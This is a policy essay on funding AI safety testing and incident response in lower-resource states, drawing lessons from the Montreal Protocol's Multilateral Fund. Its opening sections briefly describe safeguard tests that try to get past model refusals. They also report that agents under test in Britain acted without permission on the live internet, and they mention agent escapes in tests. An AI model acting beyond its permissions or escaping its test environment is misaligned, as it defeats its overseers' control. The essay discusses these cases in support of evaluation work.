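# Building AI safety evaluation capacity in lower-resource states: lessons from environmental treaty funds

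## AI safety testing, incident response and the states that lack them

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. About fifteen governments have, or are building, a public body that tests advanced systems and advises the state. These bodies are usually called AI safety institutes, though their official names vary. Most other governments cannot test an advanced system, and few have decided what they would do if one caused harm. The gap is widest in lower-resource states, meaning those without the money, staff or computing power to run their own testing programme.

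Governments negotiating environmental treaties faced a similar problem a generation ago. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, richer countries pay into a Multilateral Fund that covers developing countries' agreed costs of compliance. The fund also helps pay for the small government offices that run those countries' national ozone programmes. On climate, governments agreed in 2010 to create a Technology Mechanism, whose working arm, the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN), responds to developing countries' requests for help with climate technology. The CTCN mainly supplies experts, so countries must fund equipment and large projects from other sources. It is unclear whether a fund on either model could build AI testing and incident response in lower-resource states, because AI may differ too much from refrigerants for the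 comparison to hold.

### What the tests are

The term "safety evaluation" covers three jobs that need quite different people and equipment.

One kind of safety testing examines an application in local use. If a health ministry wants a translation tool for its rural clinics, the testers need speakers of the languages, realistic clinical phrases and someone who can tell a harmless error from a dangerous one. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) cites a finding from the UN's new scientific panel on AI that machine translation had turned antibiotics into insecticides. This testing needs little computing power and no special access to the underlying model. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026) summarises guidance from Singapore's institute, which says testers should work out which risks matter, build a realistic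 setting, gather representative data, and score both the result and how the system reached it.

A safeguard test measures how easily a user can get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and often add filters, and the tester tries to get past both. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons. According to CEPA, a policy institute that works on transatlantic affairs, all of them were fixed before the release.

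A dangerous-capability evaluation asks whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. Testers often weaken the model's safeguards on purpose and give it tools and internet access to find out the most it can do. In 2026 the British institute tested Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release, and warned that it could break into critical infrastructure that had been secure until then. This is the expensive kind of test, because it requires secure computers and specialists in weapons or hacking. Testing a model that is not yet on the market also requires the developer's consent. The tests can go wrong, as in July 2026, when agents being tested in Britain acted without permission on the live internet.

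If a model does well on one of these tests, a government still knows little about how it would do on the others. Orembo argues that a model can pass every test of its dangerous capabilities and still do harm in a country whose languages and institutions no tester considered.

AI incident response means detecting, reporting, containing and learning from harm caused by an AI system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international body, counts injury, damage to critical infrastructure, violations of rights and loss of property as harm, whether the AI system caused them directly or indirectly. Many countries already have a national or sectoral computer emergency response team, which handles cyber incidents and could take on part of this work. But such a team might never hear of harms that are not cyber incidents, such as a benefits system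 wrongly cutting off pensioners.

### Who has an institute

Britain's institute grew out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The following year, ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership is the same today. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

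The Trump administration had already dropped "safety" from the American institute's name in 2025, when it renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security and competitiveness. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) treats the change as a warning about how quickly a new government can redirect an institute. The United States has nevertheless stayed in the network. Its centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026), the federal standards agency, says the centre will keep pressing American interests in the network. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

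Outside the network, CEPA lists institutes in Germany, Brazil, Israel and China, and Wählisch adds India. Some are further along than others. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that Germany formally decided to establish its institute on 8 June 2026. Four cities were still competing to host it in early September. These five bring the total to fifteen, counting the European Union as one. None of the fifteen is on the UN's list of least developed countries.

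Kenya, the network's only African member, is the hardest case to classify. Wählisch counts it among the countries with an institute. Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, describes only a seat in the network and a scheme at the communications regulator for supervising new AI applications. Orembo says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems, the most capable models of the day. The government has shown political interest, however. The Cabinet set up a standing committee on AI on 30 June 2026, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, and by September Kenya was working with Australia, Britain and others on a declaration about AI safety, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026).

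Elsewhere in Africa, the first bodies are only now appearing. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026. *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (Whitehead, 2026) describes it as the country's first institution devoted entirely to AI. Eswatini's standards authority and a partner organisation launched an AI safety and standards centre on 27 October. Its testing laboratory is so far a proposal (allAfrica, 2026, *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*).

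Britain's institute has far more money and staff than most. It has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, its parent ministry. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). HM Treasury's announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), does not say over how many years. By comparison, the network's institutes have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff each, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on AI assessment in poorer countries.

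Funding data for the smaller bodies are poor. The personal site veda.ng lists S$10 million a year for Singapore, a Canadian pledge of C$50 million in 2024, and 20.46 crore rupees for India, which is a little over $2 million and 0.2% of the national AI programme. These figures are second-hand and mix annual sums with multi-year ones, so they support only a rough comparison. Britain's top-up alone is roughly seventy times the Indian allocation.

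An institute needs access to developers' models as well as money. CEPA reports that the British institute was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic gave access to Mythos to assess its safety. Britain has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release, partly because it hired well-known researchers from the leading laboratories, which helped the companies trust it. Wählisch points out that such access depends on companies choosing to cooperate, and that an institute that finds a serious risk cannot necessarily make a company delay a release. Even if a lower-resource state found $10 million a year, it would still have to persuade a developer to give it access.

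### The gap in figures

The most quoted figures come from the UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which followed an expert proposal for a voluntary Global Fund for AI. In 2024, 59% of member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Both percentages rest on a Stanford University index and may now be too high. Cai and Guan (2026) note in *The Differentiated Global South*, based on the 2026 edition of that index, that strategies are spreading to developing economies, but they give no new percentage.

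Having an AI strategy is weak evidence that a country can test AI systems. Many countries with a strategy lack a clear plan for carrying it out, according to the UN report. Its description of the least prepared countries is more informative than the percentages: they have hardly any expertise in government or business, unreliable internet connections, unstable power and very little structured data.

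Cai and Guan also count about 260 data centres in all of Africa, less than 6% of the number in the United States. This is a count of buildings, some of them small. It is more relevant to who can train models than to who can test them, because a team can check a translation tool over the internet without its own data centre.

The best recent evidence on incident response is the World Internet Conference's review of 24 countries. Its researchers scored public documents up to 31 August 2026 against 22 indicators. Most countries scored fairly well on having institutions but worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The review covers only these 24 countries, and scores based on public documents will miss any work that governments don't publicise. Still,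 if so few of these countries have a working reporting system, a fund for incident response would have few proven models to copy.

### Whether closing it should come first

One of the two reasons given for funding this work is that tests elsewhere miss harms to people in lower-resource states. Orembo separates the risks of a model (deception, help with weapons, hacking) from the risks of its deployment, such as credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance or an automated welfare system with no route of appeal. The UN's scientific panel found that AI systems are least predictable in low-resource settings and that the risks fall disproportionately on poorer countries. Testers in London or San Francisco are unlikely to find these failures because they do not test in the languages or offices where the failures occur.

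This is a good argument for local testing but a weaker one for copying the British institute. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* objects that governments built these institutes to watch frontier models for biological and cyber risk, loss of control and election interference, so the systems already in use in poorer countries fall outside their mandate. That is too sweeping, since Singapore's institute wrote the guidance on testing whole systems in realistic settings, but it seems about right as a description of where most of the effort goes.

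The other reason is that harm crosses borders. An AI agent or a stolen model can run on a server in a country that no authority monitors and cause damage anywhere. The World Internet Conference's paper lists cross-border exchange of risk information among the most evident gaps. There is little evidence, however, that unmonitored countries are a source of such harm. The best-known escapes of AI agents in 2026 began in tests by the British institute and by OpenAI, not in unmonitored countries. But a country that doesn't record incidents won't appear in the records, so the lack of cases proves little.

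One objection to both reasons is that a poor country has better uses for the money. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue the opposite in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, but they fairly describe the concern that putting safety first may delay the adoption of AI and deprive developing countries of its benefits. Many governments seem to lean towards this view. Cai and Guan class most African Union members as "development-first", and the Secretary-General's report lists computing power, data, models and skills first among the needs, with no separate entry for safety testing.

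There is also a case for funding basic services before either safety testing or incident response, and Orembo's analysis partly supports it. Safety rules written in rich countries assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and a press that exposes failures. Where those are missing, finding that a system is unsafe may change nothing. Orembo concludes that Africa needs its own institutions to produce evidence, probably a shared regional one, but a finance minister could conclude from the same passage that the money should go to courts and the power grid.

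Wiaterek and colleagues reply that spending on safety pays for itself because people adopt technology they trust. They point to M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, whose security reassured its users, and to the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated. These are analogies, since neither case involved testing an AI system. Their figures on the cost of insecurity vary in reliability. A 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies cost Costa Rica about 2.4% of a year's GDP, a serious loss for a small state. Their claim that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, cannot be right, because $4.12 billion is well under 1% of the continent's output.

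The conflict over money may be smaller than it looks, because testing takes a tiny share of a government's AI spending, if India's allocation is any guide. A shortage of skilled people is probably the bigger constraint, since the few engineers who could test a system are the same ones a ministry needs to run it. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, links safety in poorer countries to inclusion, institutional readiness and fair access to computing power and data.

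Testing an application that a government is about to buy is the easiest spending to defend, since it protects the purchase and the people who will depend on it. A very poor state would find it much harder to justify paying for dangerous-capability evaluation, because most of the benefit would go to people in other countries. If the evaluation is worth doing there, those other countries have a reason to pay for it. A similar shared interest lay behind the Multilateral Fund.

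## How the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund works

In return for the Multilateral Fund's money, developing countries agreed to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals by fixed dates, though later than developed countries. The fund has set its budgets for three years at a time since 1991. In a typical cycle, experts estimate the need, governments agree on a sum, a committee spends it on national plans, and countries report how much of each chemical they still use. The experts use those reports in their next estimate.

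### The bargain

Developing countries with later deadlines are called Article 5 countries, after the clause that defines them. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that services the treaty, says in *Article 5* that a developing country qualified if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the first chemicals on the treaty's list. These were CFCs, common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, common in fire extinguishers. Qualifying countries could delay the original cuts by ten years.

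The limits become binding once the delay ends. Many factories adopted HCFCs because they do less damage than CFCs, but Article 5 countries had to hold their HCFC use to its 2009–2010 average from 2013, then cut it to 10% below that average in 2015, 35% below in 2020 and 67.5% below in 2025. They must reach zero in 2030, apart from a small allowance until 2040, mainly for servicing old equipment. HFCs, the next generation of refrigerants, do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments added them to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Most Article 5 countries had to freeze their HFC use in 2024, while India, Pakistan and eight Middle Eastern states have until 2028.

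The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* requires richer countries to pay "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, with money that comes on top of their existing aid. An incremental cost is the extra cost of meeting a commitment, beyond what a country or firm would have spent anyway. Because costs must be "agreed", a government has to persuade a committee that each one is real and necessary, and donors hold half the committee's seats.

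Article 5 of the treaty also makes developing countries' compliance depend on receiving money and technology. If a government has taken every practicable step and still cannot meet a limit because the help was inadequate, it can notify the Secretariat. The other parties (the states that have joined the treaty) must then consider the case at their next meeting, and they cannot use the non-compliance procedure against that country until they do.

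### Why India and China held out

The 1987 treaty offered developing countries extra time but no fund, and India and China stayed out. At a 1989 ozone conference in London, the two countries told delegates from 124 nations that they would find it difficult to sign until industrialised countries set up a fund to help them switch to costlier substitutes, according to a news report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education.

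Both countries used very little CFC per person because few of their households owned a refrigerator, but both expected ownership to rise. They could fairly argue that others had caused the problem. They also had leverage, because together they held more than a third of the world's people and could have undone much of what the cuts elsewhere achieved if they had built their refrigerator industries on CFCs.

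The dispute was over technology as well as money, because companies in rich countries held the patents and know-how for the substitutes. In August 1990 India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told the upper house of parliament that developed and developing countries had disagreed over technology transfer and how to finance it (Rajya Sabha, 1990). That year the Indian and Chinese delegations had drafted their own terms: funding for the agreed incremental costs, a grace period of about ten years, and a commitment to make the technology available to all countries.

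At a working group before the decisive London meeting of June 1990, one delegation proposed a mechanism inside the World Bank that would draw on the Bank's existing resources instead of a new fund, according to the report published by the Ozone Secretariat. There was also no good estimate of the total cost, and Brazil, China, Egypt and India were still preparing their first cost studies. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), a proposal from the head of the UN Environment Programme, suggested an interim mechanism for 1991 to 1993 that would cover all agreed incremental costs.

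The London meeting created the fund on broadly those terms. India and China got new money, and the World Bank became one of four agencies that carry out projects, with no control over the fund. The Multilateral Fund lists its first budget, for 1991–1993, as $160 million, whereas the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the treaty's standing group of technical experts, gives $240 million. The most likely explanation is that the London deal allowed the budget to grow if large developing countries joined the treaty, as India did in June 1992.

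India and China got less on technology. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, an Indian critique, argues that Article 5 countries had to buy technology on the open market from companies unwilling to give up their monopolies. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes the treaty's success to the negotiations between rich and poor countries but, as the title indicates, doubts that other treaties can copy it.

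### Trade restrictions

The fund gave countries a reason to join the treaty, and the treaty's trade rules penalized those that stayed out. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required every party to ban imports of CFCs and halons from states outside the treaty from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. Parties also had to list products containing the chemicals and, unless they objected to the list, stop importing those products from outside states. They could not offer new subsidies, credits or insurance for exporting equipment that would help those states make the chemicals. A country with no chemical plants of its own therefore lost most of its legal supply if it stayed out.

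Later amendments extended the bans to newer chemicals. A state counts as an outsider for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted, so a state that joins the treaty but refuses an amendment cannot keep trading freely in the chemicals that amendment covers. The parties can exempt an outsider if they find that it fully complies with the limits and has submitted data to prove it. States therefore have little to gain from refusing to join, because an outsider that wants to trade has to make the same cuts, and a developing country outside the treaty has to make them without the fund's money.

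Members that break their limits face a slower and gentler procedure. An Implementation Committee looks into the case and recommends a way back to compliance. The parties usually begin with assistance, and they can then issue a caution and, as a last step, suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

The parties had never suspended a country's trading rights until November 2025, when they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026). The fund's committee had already approved about $23.6 million for North Korea when the parties found that the country had exceeded its 2019 HCFC limit. It had used 72.27 ODP-tonnes, a unit that weights each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer, against a limit of 70.2, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*.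 The government then submitted a plan to return to compliance by 2023.

It did not keep to the plan. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* sets out the figures:

| Year | Production | Production limit | Consumption | Consumption limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.81 | 24.80 | 58.03 | 58.00 |
| 2023 | 24.77 | 0 | 57.76 | 33.20 |
| 2024 | 21.61 | 17.9 | 51.43 | 50.7 |

*North Korea's HCFC production and consumption, in ODP-tonnes.*

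North Korea's 2021 breach was trivial and its 2024 breach fairly small. The other parties seem to have lost patience because North Korea ignored repeated requests to explain the figures and never sent a revised plan, even though the parties had warned it in three decisions that they might cut off its supply.

The suspension lasts until the country complies again or the parties decide otherwise. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. North Korea consumed 51 tonnes in 2024, of which about 30 were net imports. A trade ban can stop those imports, but not the 22 tonnes that North Korea produces itself.

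### Who decides

An Executive Committee of fourteen governments runs the fund between the annual meetings of all the parties. Seven members come from Article 5 countries and seven from the rest. Each group chooses its own members, and the chair alternates between the groups every year. Under its terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*, the committee can write the eligibility rules, divide the money among the agencies and approve national programmes. It must also assess every project with agreed incremental costs above $500,000, and it hears complaints from countries about decisions on smaller ones.

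The members try to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority within both the donor and recipient groups. When all fourteen members vote, this means ten votes, including at least four from each group. Four members of either group can therefore block any decision, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* presents this as the reason neither group dominates the fund.

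The parties use the same rule when they all meet to set the fund's budget, where it mostly protects the donors. Of the treaty's 198 parties, 144 are Article 5 countries. That is more than two-thirds, so under an ordinary two-thirds rule the recipients could set the budget on their own and leave the others to pay it.

*Financing environmental policies in the South*, an early analysis of the fund, calls the recipients' equal voting power "an almost revolutionary precedent". This seems fair, because votes at the World Bank largely followed shareholdings. But Birmpili (2023), in *Funding for Good*, a presentation of the fund's work, reports that the committee has always decided by consensus rather than by vote. The voting rule probably still shapes the bargaining, since each side knows the other could block a proposal.

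The committee contracts four implementing agencies to run projects: the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and the World Bank. A country picks an agency, which helps prepare the request, submits it and carries out the project after approval. The fund's secretariat, which is independent of the agencies, checks each request against the rules before the committee sees it. Governments cannot speak on their own projects at committee meetings, so the agency also has to argue their case. The agencies charge fees for this work, which the expert panel assumes add an average of 9.6% to project costs.

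### How the fund gets its money

The parties decide every three years how much money the fund will have, in a process called the replenishment. A year earlier, they start negotiating the instructions to the expert panel that will estimate the need, which determine what the panel counts. According to *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, by the environmental campaign group EIA, donors and recipients began far apart on these instructions in 2025, "as usual". For 2027–2029, the parties told the panel to base its estimate on what compliance requires, independently of the fund's own business plan, and to use past costs as well as the official cost ceilings.

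The panel uses each country's baseline, the level of use from which the treaty measures cuts, to work out how many kilograms the country still has to eliminate to meet its next targets. It leaves out cuts that existing plans already cover and counts the money promised for those separately. It then multiplies the remaining kilograms by a cost per kilogram for each sector, such as foam or air conditioning. For manufacturing, it deducts 15% because the fund does not pay for the foreign-owned share of a company. It then adds the running costs of the fund and of national ozone offices.

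In May 2026 this produced a range of $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion. Much of the spread came from timing, because paying for the next stage of HFC cuts early would require roughly $270 million more in these three years and less later. Estimates for HCFCs differed by about $120 million depending on whether they used past costs or official ceilings.

Donors also dispute the baseline. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that at talks in July, Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted the panel to use countries' actual consumption instead of the maximum the treaty allows them. If a country already uses less than its limit, using the limit as the baseline means the fund pays for some cuts that have happened anyway. But a country whose demand for cooling is growing fast may need that room, and several Article 5 countries insisted on the panel's figures. In November the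 parties settled on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat, well below a revised estimate that allAfrica put at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion.

Once the parties have agreed the total, each richer country pays according to the UN scale of assessments, which also sets its dues to the UN, except that no country pays more than 22% of the total. For 2024–2026, the parties approved a budget of $965 million, of which $525.6 million was new contributions and the rest came from earlier budgets and interest. At 22% of the new contributions, the largest contributor would owe about $116 million over three years, or $39 million a year.

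Donor governments can pay in cash or with promissory notes. They can also count some of their own bilateral projects toward their contributions, as long as the projects provide additional resources, relate strictly to compliance with the Protocol and meet agreed incremental costs. Since 2000 the parties have fixed exchange rates for each three-year period, so donors know what they will owe in their own currencies.

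### Calculating an incremental cost

Birmpili defines incremental cost as the difference in cost between the status quo and compliance. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII* lists the costs that qualify. For a factory, these include new equipment, patents and royalties, retraining, research to adapt the technology to local conditions, and the cost of having to close early. Higher running costs count only for a transition period. The committee should take savings into account, choose the most cost-effective option, and check that nobody claims the same cost twice.

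Suppose a refrigerator manufacturer uses 50,000 kilograms of an HCFC each year to blow insulating foam. It wants to switch to a cheaper gas, but that gas is flammable and works only with more expensive foam ingredients. The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from an approved project.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| New foaming machine and fire-safety equipment | $500,000 |
| Trials and staff training | $60,000 |
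| Dearer ingredients, $90,000 a year for two years | $180,000 |
| Minus savings on the gas, $30,000 a year for two years | −$60,000 |
| **Incremental cost** | **$680,000** |
| Minus the 25% of the company that foreigners own | −$170,000 |
| **Eligible cost** | **$510,000** |
| Eligible cost per kilogram (divided by 50,000 kg) | $10.20 |
| Cost ceiling per kilogram for this sector | $9.00 |
| **Largest possible grant (50,000 kg × $9.00)** | **$450,000** |

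The project costs $60,000 more than the ceiling allows, so the company must pay that amount, plus the $170,000 that corresponds to its foreign owners' share. At the average rate, the agency's fee would add about $43,000 to the fund's spending.

The result depends heavily on how many years of running costs the committee counts. Counting five years instead of two would raise the eligible cost to $645,000, or $12.90 a kilogram. With no limit on the number of years, the fund would subsidise the company's ingredients indefinitely. The ceiling pushes companies and agencies towards cheap solutions, and it lets the committee compare a foam factory in Egypt with one in Indonesia without judging every invoice.

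It is hardest to establish what the company would have done anyway. If its old foaming machine was about to wear out, it would soon have bought a new one, and only the difference in price between the two types is incremental. If the new machine can also make twice as many refrigerators, part of its cost is an ordinary business investment. The company knows much more about this than the fund's staff do and has an incentive to present the whole purchase as a cost of compliance. The secretariat's review is meant to catch such claims, but reviewers cannot be certain what a company would have bought.

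The rules can also exclude companies that deserve help. Development Alternatives describes small Indian businesses that filled aerosol cans and wanted to switch to hydrocarbons, which are flammable, but could not afford to meet the safety standards. The criteria for support had become so complicated that these businesses had no hope of getting it. The fund now has higher ceilings for small and medium-sized companies in some sectors, and the expert panel used these ceilings in one version of its 2026 estimate.

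The method has faults, but it lets donors and recipients argue about funding in a common unit, dollars per kilogram. AI safety testing has no obvious measure of output comparable to kilograms.

### Paying for verified cuts

In its early years, the fund mostly paid for projects at individual factories. But the treaty limits a country's total use of the controlled chemicals, and each project cut only one factory's use. If a competitor expanded and used the chemicals that factory had given up, the fund would have paid for a cut that did not reduce the country's total.

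The committee therefore moved towards multi-year agreements with whole countries. The committee and the government first agree on a starting point, which is the amount of consumption for which the country can claim funding. The government then accepts a limit on national consumption for each year of the plan, and in return the committee approves a total sum in principle and pays it in instalments, called tranches. Before releasing a tranche, the committee reviews the country's consumption data and, where the rules require it, an independent verification of them. Birmpili calls this a performance-based funding model. Agencies must also return any money left over from a completed project within twelve months.

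In HCFC plans, the last tranche is due in the final year and must make up 10% of the funding for refrigeration servicing, the trade that repairs and refills existing equipment. Withholding it would be a fairly small penalty for a government that loses interest halfway, but the earlier tranches also depend on results.

The agreements prevent the fund from paying twice for the same phase-out. Once it has agreed to finance a country's complete phase-out of HCFCs, the country has no remaining consumption eligible for funding. The government can later ask to change its targets, for example to use the servicing allowance after 2030, but it gets no extra money. However, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel counted three countries with cancelled HCFC plans in 2026.

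These national plans receive more money than the average project. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), the committee had approved $174.5 million for first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries by late 2026, or about $1.9 million per country. Since it began, the fund has approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects of all kinds, an average of roughly $420,000 each.

Payment by results suits refrigerants quite well. The chemicals come from a limited number of plants or arrive at a port in cylinders, so officials can count them. But a verifier working from import records will miss smuggled cylinders. The arrangement also relies on someone in each country keeping good records, and in many countries nobody did this before the fund began paying for it.

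### National ozone units

The fund's institutional-strengthening grants support a national ozone unit, an office inside each Article 5 government. The unit's staff help write regulations, organise training, work with the fund's implementing agencies and make sure projects finish on time. Without them, an agency would have to set up new contacts in the country for each project.

Much of the work involves import licences. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4B* requires every party to license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, whether new, used or recycled. The original deadline was 2000, with extra time for developing countries on some chemicals, and the parties later added HFCs to the requirement. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XX/14* notes that by 2008, 159 countries had told the Secretariat that their licensing systems were in place.

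Governments use licences to enforce import quotas. Each year the government decides how much of a chemical may enter the country, in line with its treaty limit, and divides that amount among importers. Importers need a licence for each shipment or period, depending on national rules. When the quota runs out, legal imports stop. The licences also provide the data that the government reports to the Secretariat, which are used to determine whether the country has complied and whether it receives its next tranche.

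This system depends on customs officers recognising the chemicals, which is difficult because refrigerants come in similar-looking cylinders and smugglers can label a banned gas as a legal one. The fund therefore pays to train customs officers, with the ozone units' help. It also trains refrigeration technicians, who can reduce demand by repairing leaks and recovering old gas instead of releasing it.

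Article 10 also requires the fund to pay for clearing-house functions, such as studies of what a country needs, workshops and the exchange of information. UNEP does much of this through its Compliance Assistance Programme, which the fund finances. It also runs regional networks where ozone officers from neighbouring countries meet regularly. The meetings let new officers learn from people who have already written a quota rule or dealt with a difficult importer. They also help with enforcement, because an officer who doubts a shipment's papers can much more easily ask a counterpart they have met whether the exporting country licensed it.

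The expert panel put the cost of this standing capacity at $129 million for 2027–2029, about a tenth of its lowest estimate of total need. That sum also covers UNEP's programme, the agencies' core staff and the fund's running costs. If all of it went to the 144 countries, each would receive about $300,000 a year, so the average institutional-strengthening grant must be much smaller. In a small country, such a grant can pay for an office of only a few people.

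The separate grants matter most to countries that use very little refrigerant. A payment per kilogram gives them almost nothing, but they still need an ozone officer, a licensing law and trained customs staff. Cuba raised this problem at the July 2026 talks, and the Cook Islands and Samoa said Pacific islands must carry out the full set of activities despite their tiny consumption. The panel conceded that its estimates for such countries mainly covered fixed costs and training and left little for anything else.

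## What the Multilateral Fund achieved and where it fell short

By June 2026 the Multilateral Fund had approved about $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, and 86% of the projects were complete, according to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. These countries have stopped using CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride, methyl bromide and methyl chloroform, except for exempted uses, and they should finish phasing out HCFCs by 2030. The head of the Ozone Secretariat told the treaty's members at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali that they had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide.

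The 99.5% figure covers the whole treaty, including cuts that rich countries paid for themselves. It excludes chemicals used as raw material for other products, which the treaty does not limit. The fund's own count is 510,094 ODP-tonnes since 1991, which works out to about $8.80 in approved funding per kilogram. That cost is rough because the count adds production to consumption, so the same tonne can be counted twice, once at the plant that made it and again at the factory that used it.

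The fund also puts the cost of its climate benefit at 7 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide. This figure seems to come from dividing about $3.6 billion of spending by the 51.1 billion tonnes of emissions that developing countries avoided between 1995 and 2021. The calculation attributes all of those tonnes to the fund, including any that companies would have avoided without a grant.

### How much of this the fund caused

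Nobody can put a percentage on the fund's contribution. Nearly every developing country in the treaty could draw on it, so there is no large group of similar countries that faced the limits without the money. The fund, the tighter limits and the first trade bans also arrived at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The best-known early assessment is *The Montreal Protocol Multilateral Fund* (1996), in which Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman traced how governments negotiated the fund, wrote its rules and approved its first projects. They called the fund a partial success. The promise of money had helped bring large developing countries into the treaty, but approved projects were slow to produce results. Developing countries faced no binding limit on CFCs until 1999, so it was too early to judge whether they would comply.

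The parties later hired the consultants ICF International, whose *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012) drew on project records and interviews and found the fund effective and efficient. This is fairly good evidence that the projects did what they were meant to do, but much weaker evidence that the grants caused the results, since project records don't show what a factory would have done without a grant.

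Some companies would have stopped using CFCs without the fund, because substitutes were cheap for certain uses. Aerosol makers could fill cans with hydrocarbons, which cost less than CFCs, and electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with water. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), James Murdoch and Todd Sandler studied CFC cuts in 61 countries between 1986 and 1989. Countries cut more than the treaty required, and richer countries cut more than poorer ones. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that governments were largely doing what already suited them. But their data end before the fund began, and their findings suggest that a fund could add the most in poorer countries, where voluntary cuts were smallest.

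The industry was also unusually easy to change. According to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026), a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of the large American ones stood to gain from a faster switch because they already held patents on the next generation of chemicals. Production in developing countries is also concentrated. When the treaty's experts estimated the cost of cutting HFC production for 2027–2029, they had to consider only two developing countries, China and India.

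The fund's effect is hard to separate from that of the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the restrictions made staying outside the treaty unattractive, while payments made joining acceptable to poorer countries. On this account, each depended on the other, and without the money India and China might have stayed out to test whether members would enforce the restrictions.

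Russia and several of its neighbours are the closest thing to a comparison group, because they had to meet the deadlines for developed countries without access to the Multilateral Fund. They missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC use. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, then paid for conversions away from CFCs, and with further donor money Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000. This sequence suggests that money mattered, but these countries' economies were also collapsing and their governments struggled to enforce any rule.

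The fund probably made its biggest difference by getting India and China to sign the Montreal Protocol, then closing chemical plants and paying for offices and licensing systems that poor governments would not have funded themselves. It probably mattered less in export industries, whose foreign customers were giving up CFCs anyway. The record is an uncomfortable precedent for an AI safety fund because the money had so much help from trade bans and from companies selling better alternatives.

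### Substitutes that had to be replaced in turn

Many of the factories the fund converted in the 1990s switched from CFCs to HCFCs, which the treaty also controlled. Per kilogram, the common HCFCs do at most about a tenth as much damage to the ozone layer as CFCs. Governments knew this was a stopgap and were already calling HCFCs "transitional substances" in 1990. But HCFCs worked in existing equipment and were often the cheapest option, which the fund's rules favoured. As the HCFC limits approached, the committee agreed to pay for second conversions at some of these factories.

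Much of the industry then moved to HFCs, whose warming effect cancelled about one-tenth of the treaty's climate benefit, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*. The net climate benefit was still large because CFCs were also powerful greenhouse gases. However, the fund is now paying to remove chemicals that its earlier projects helped to spread.

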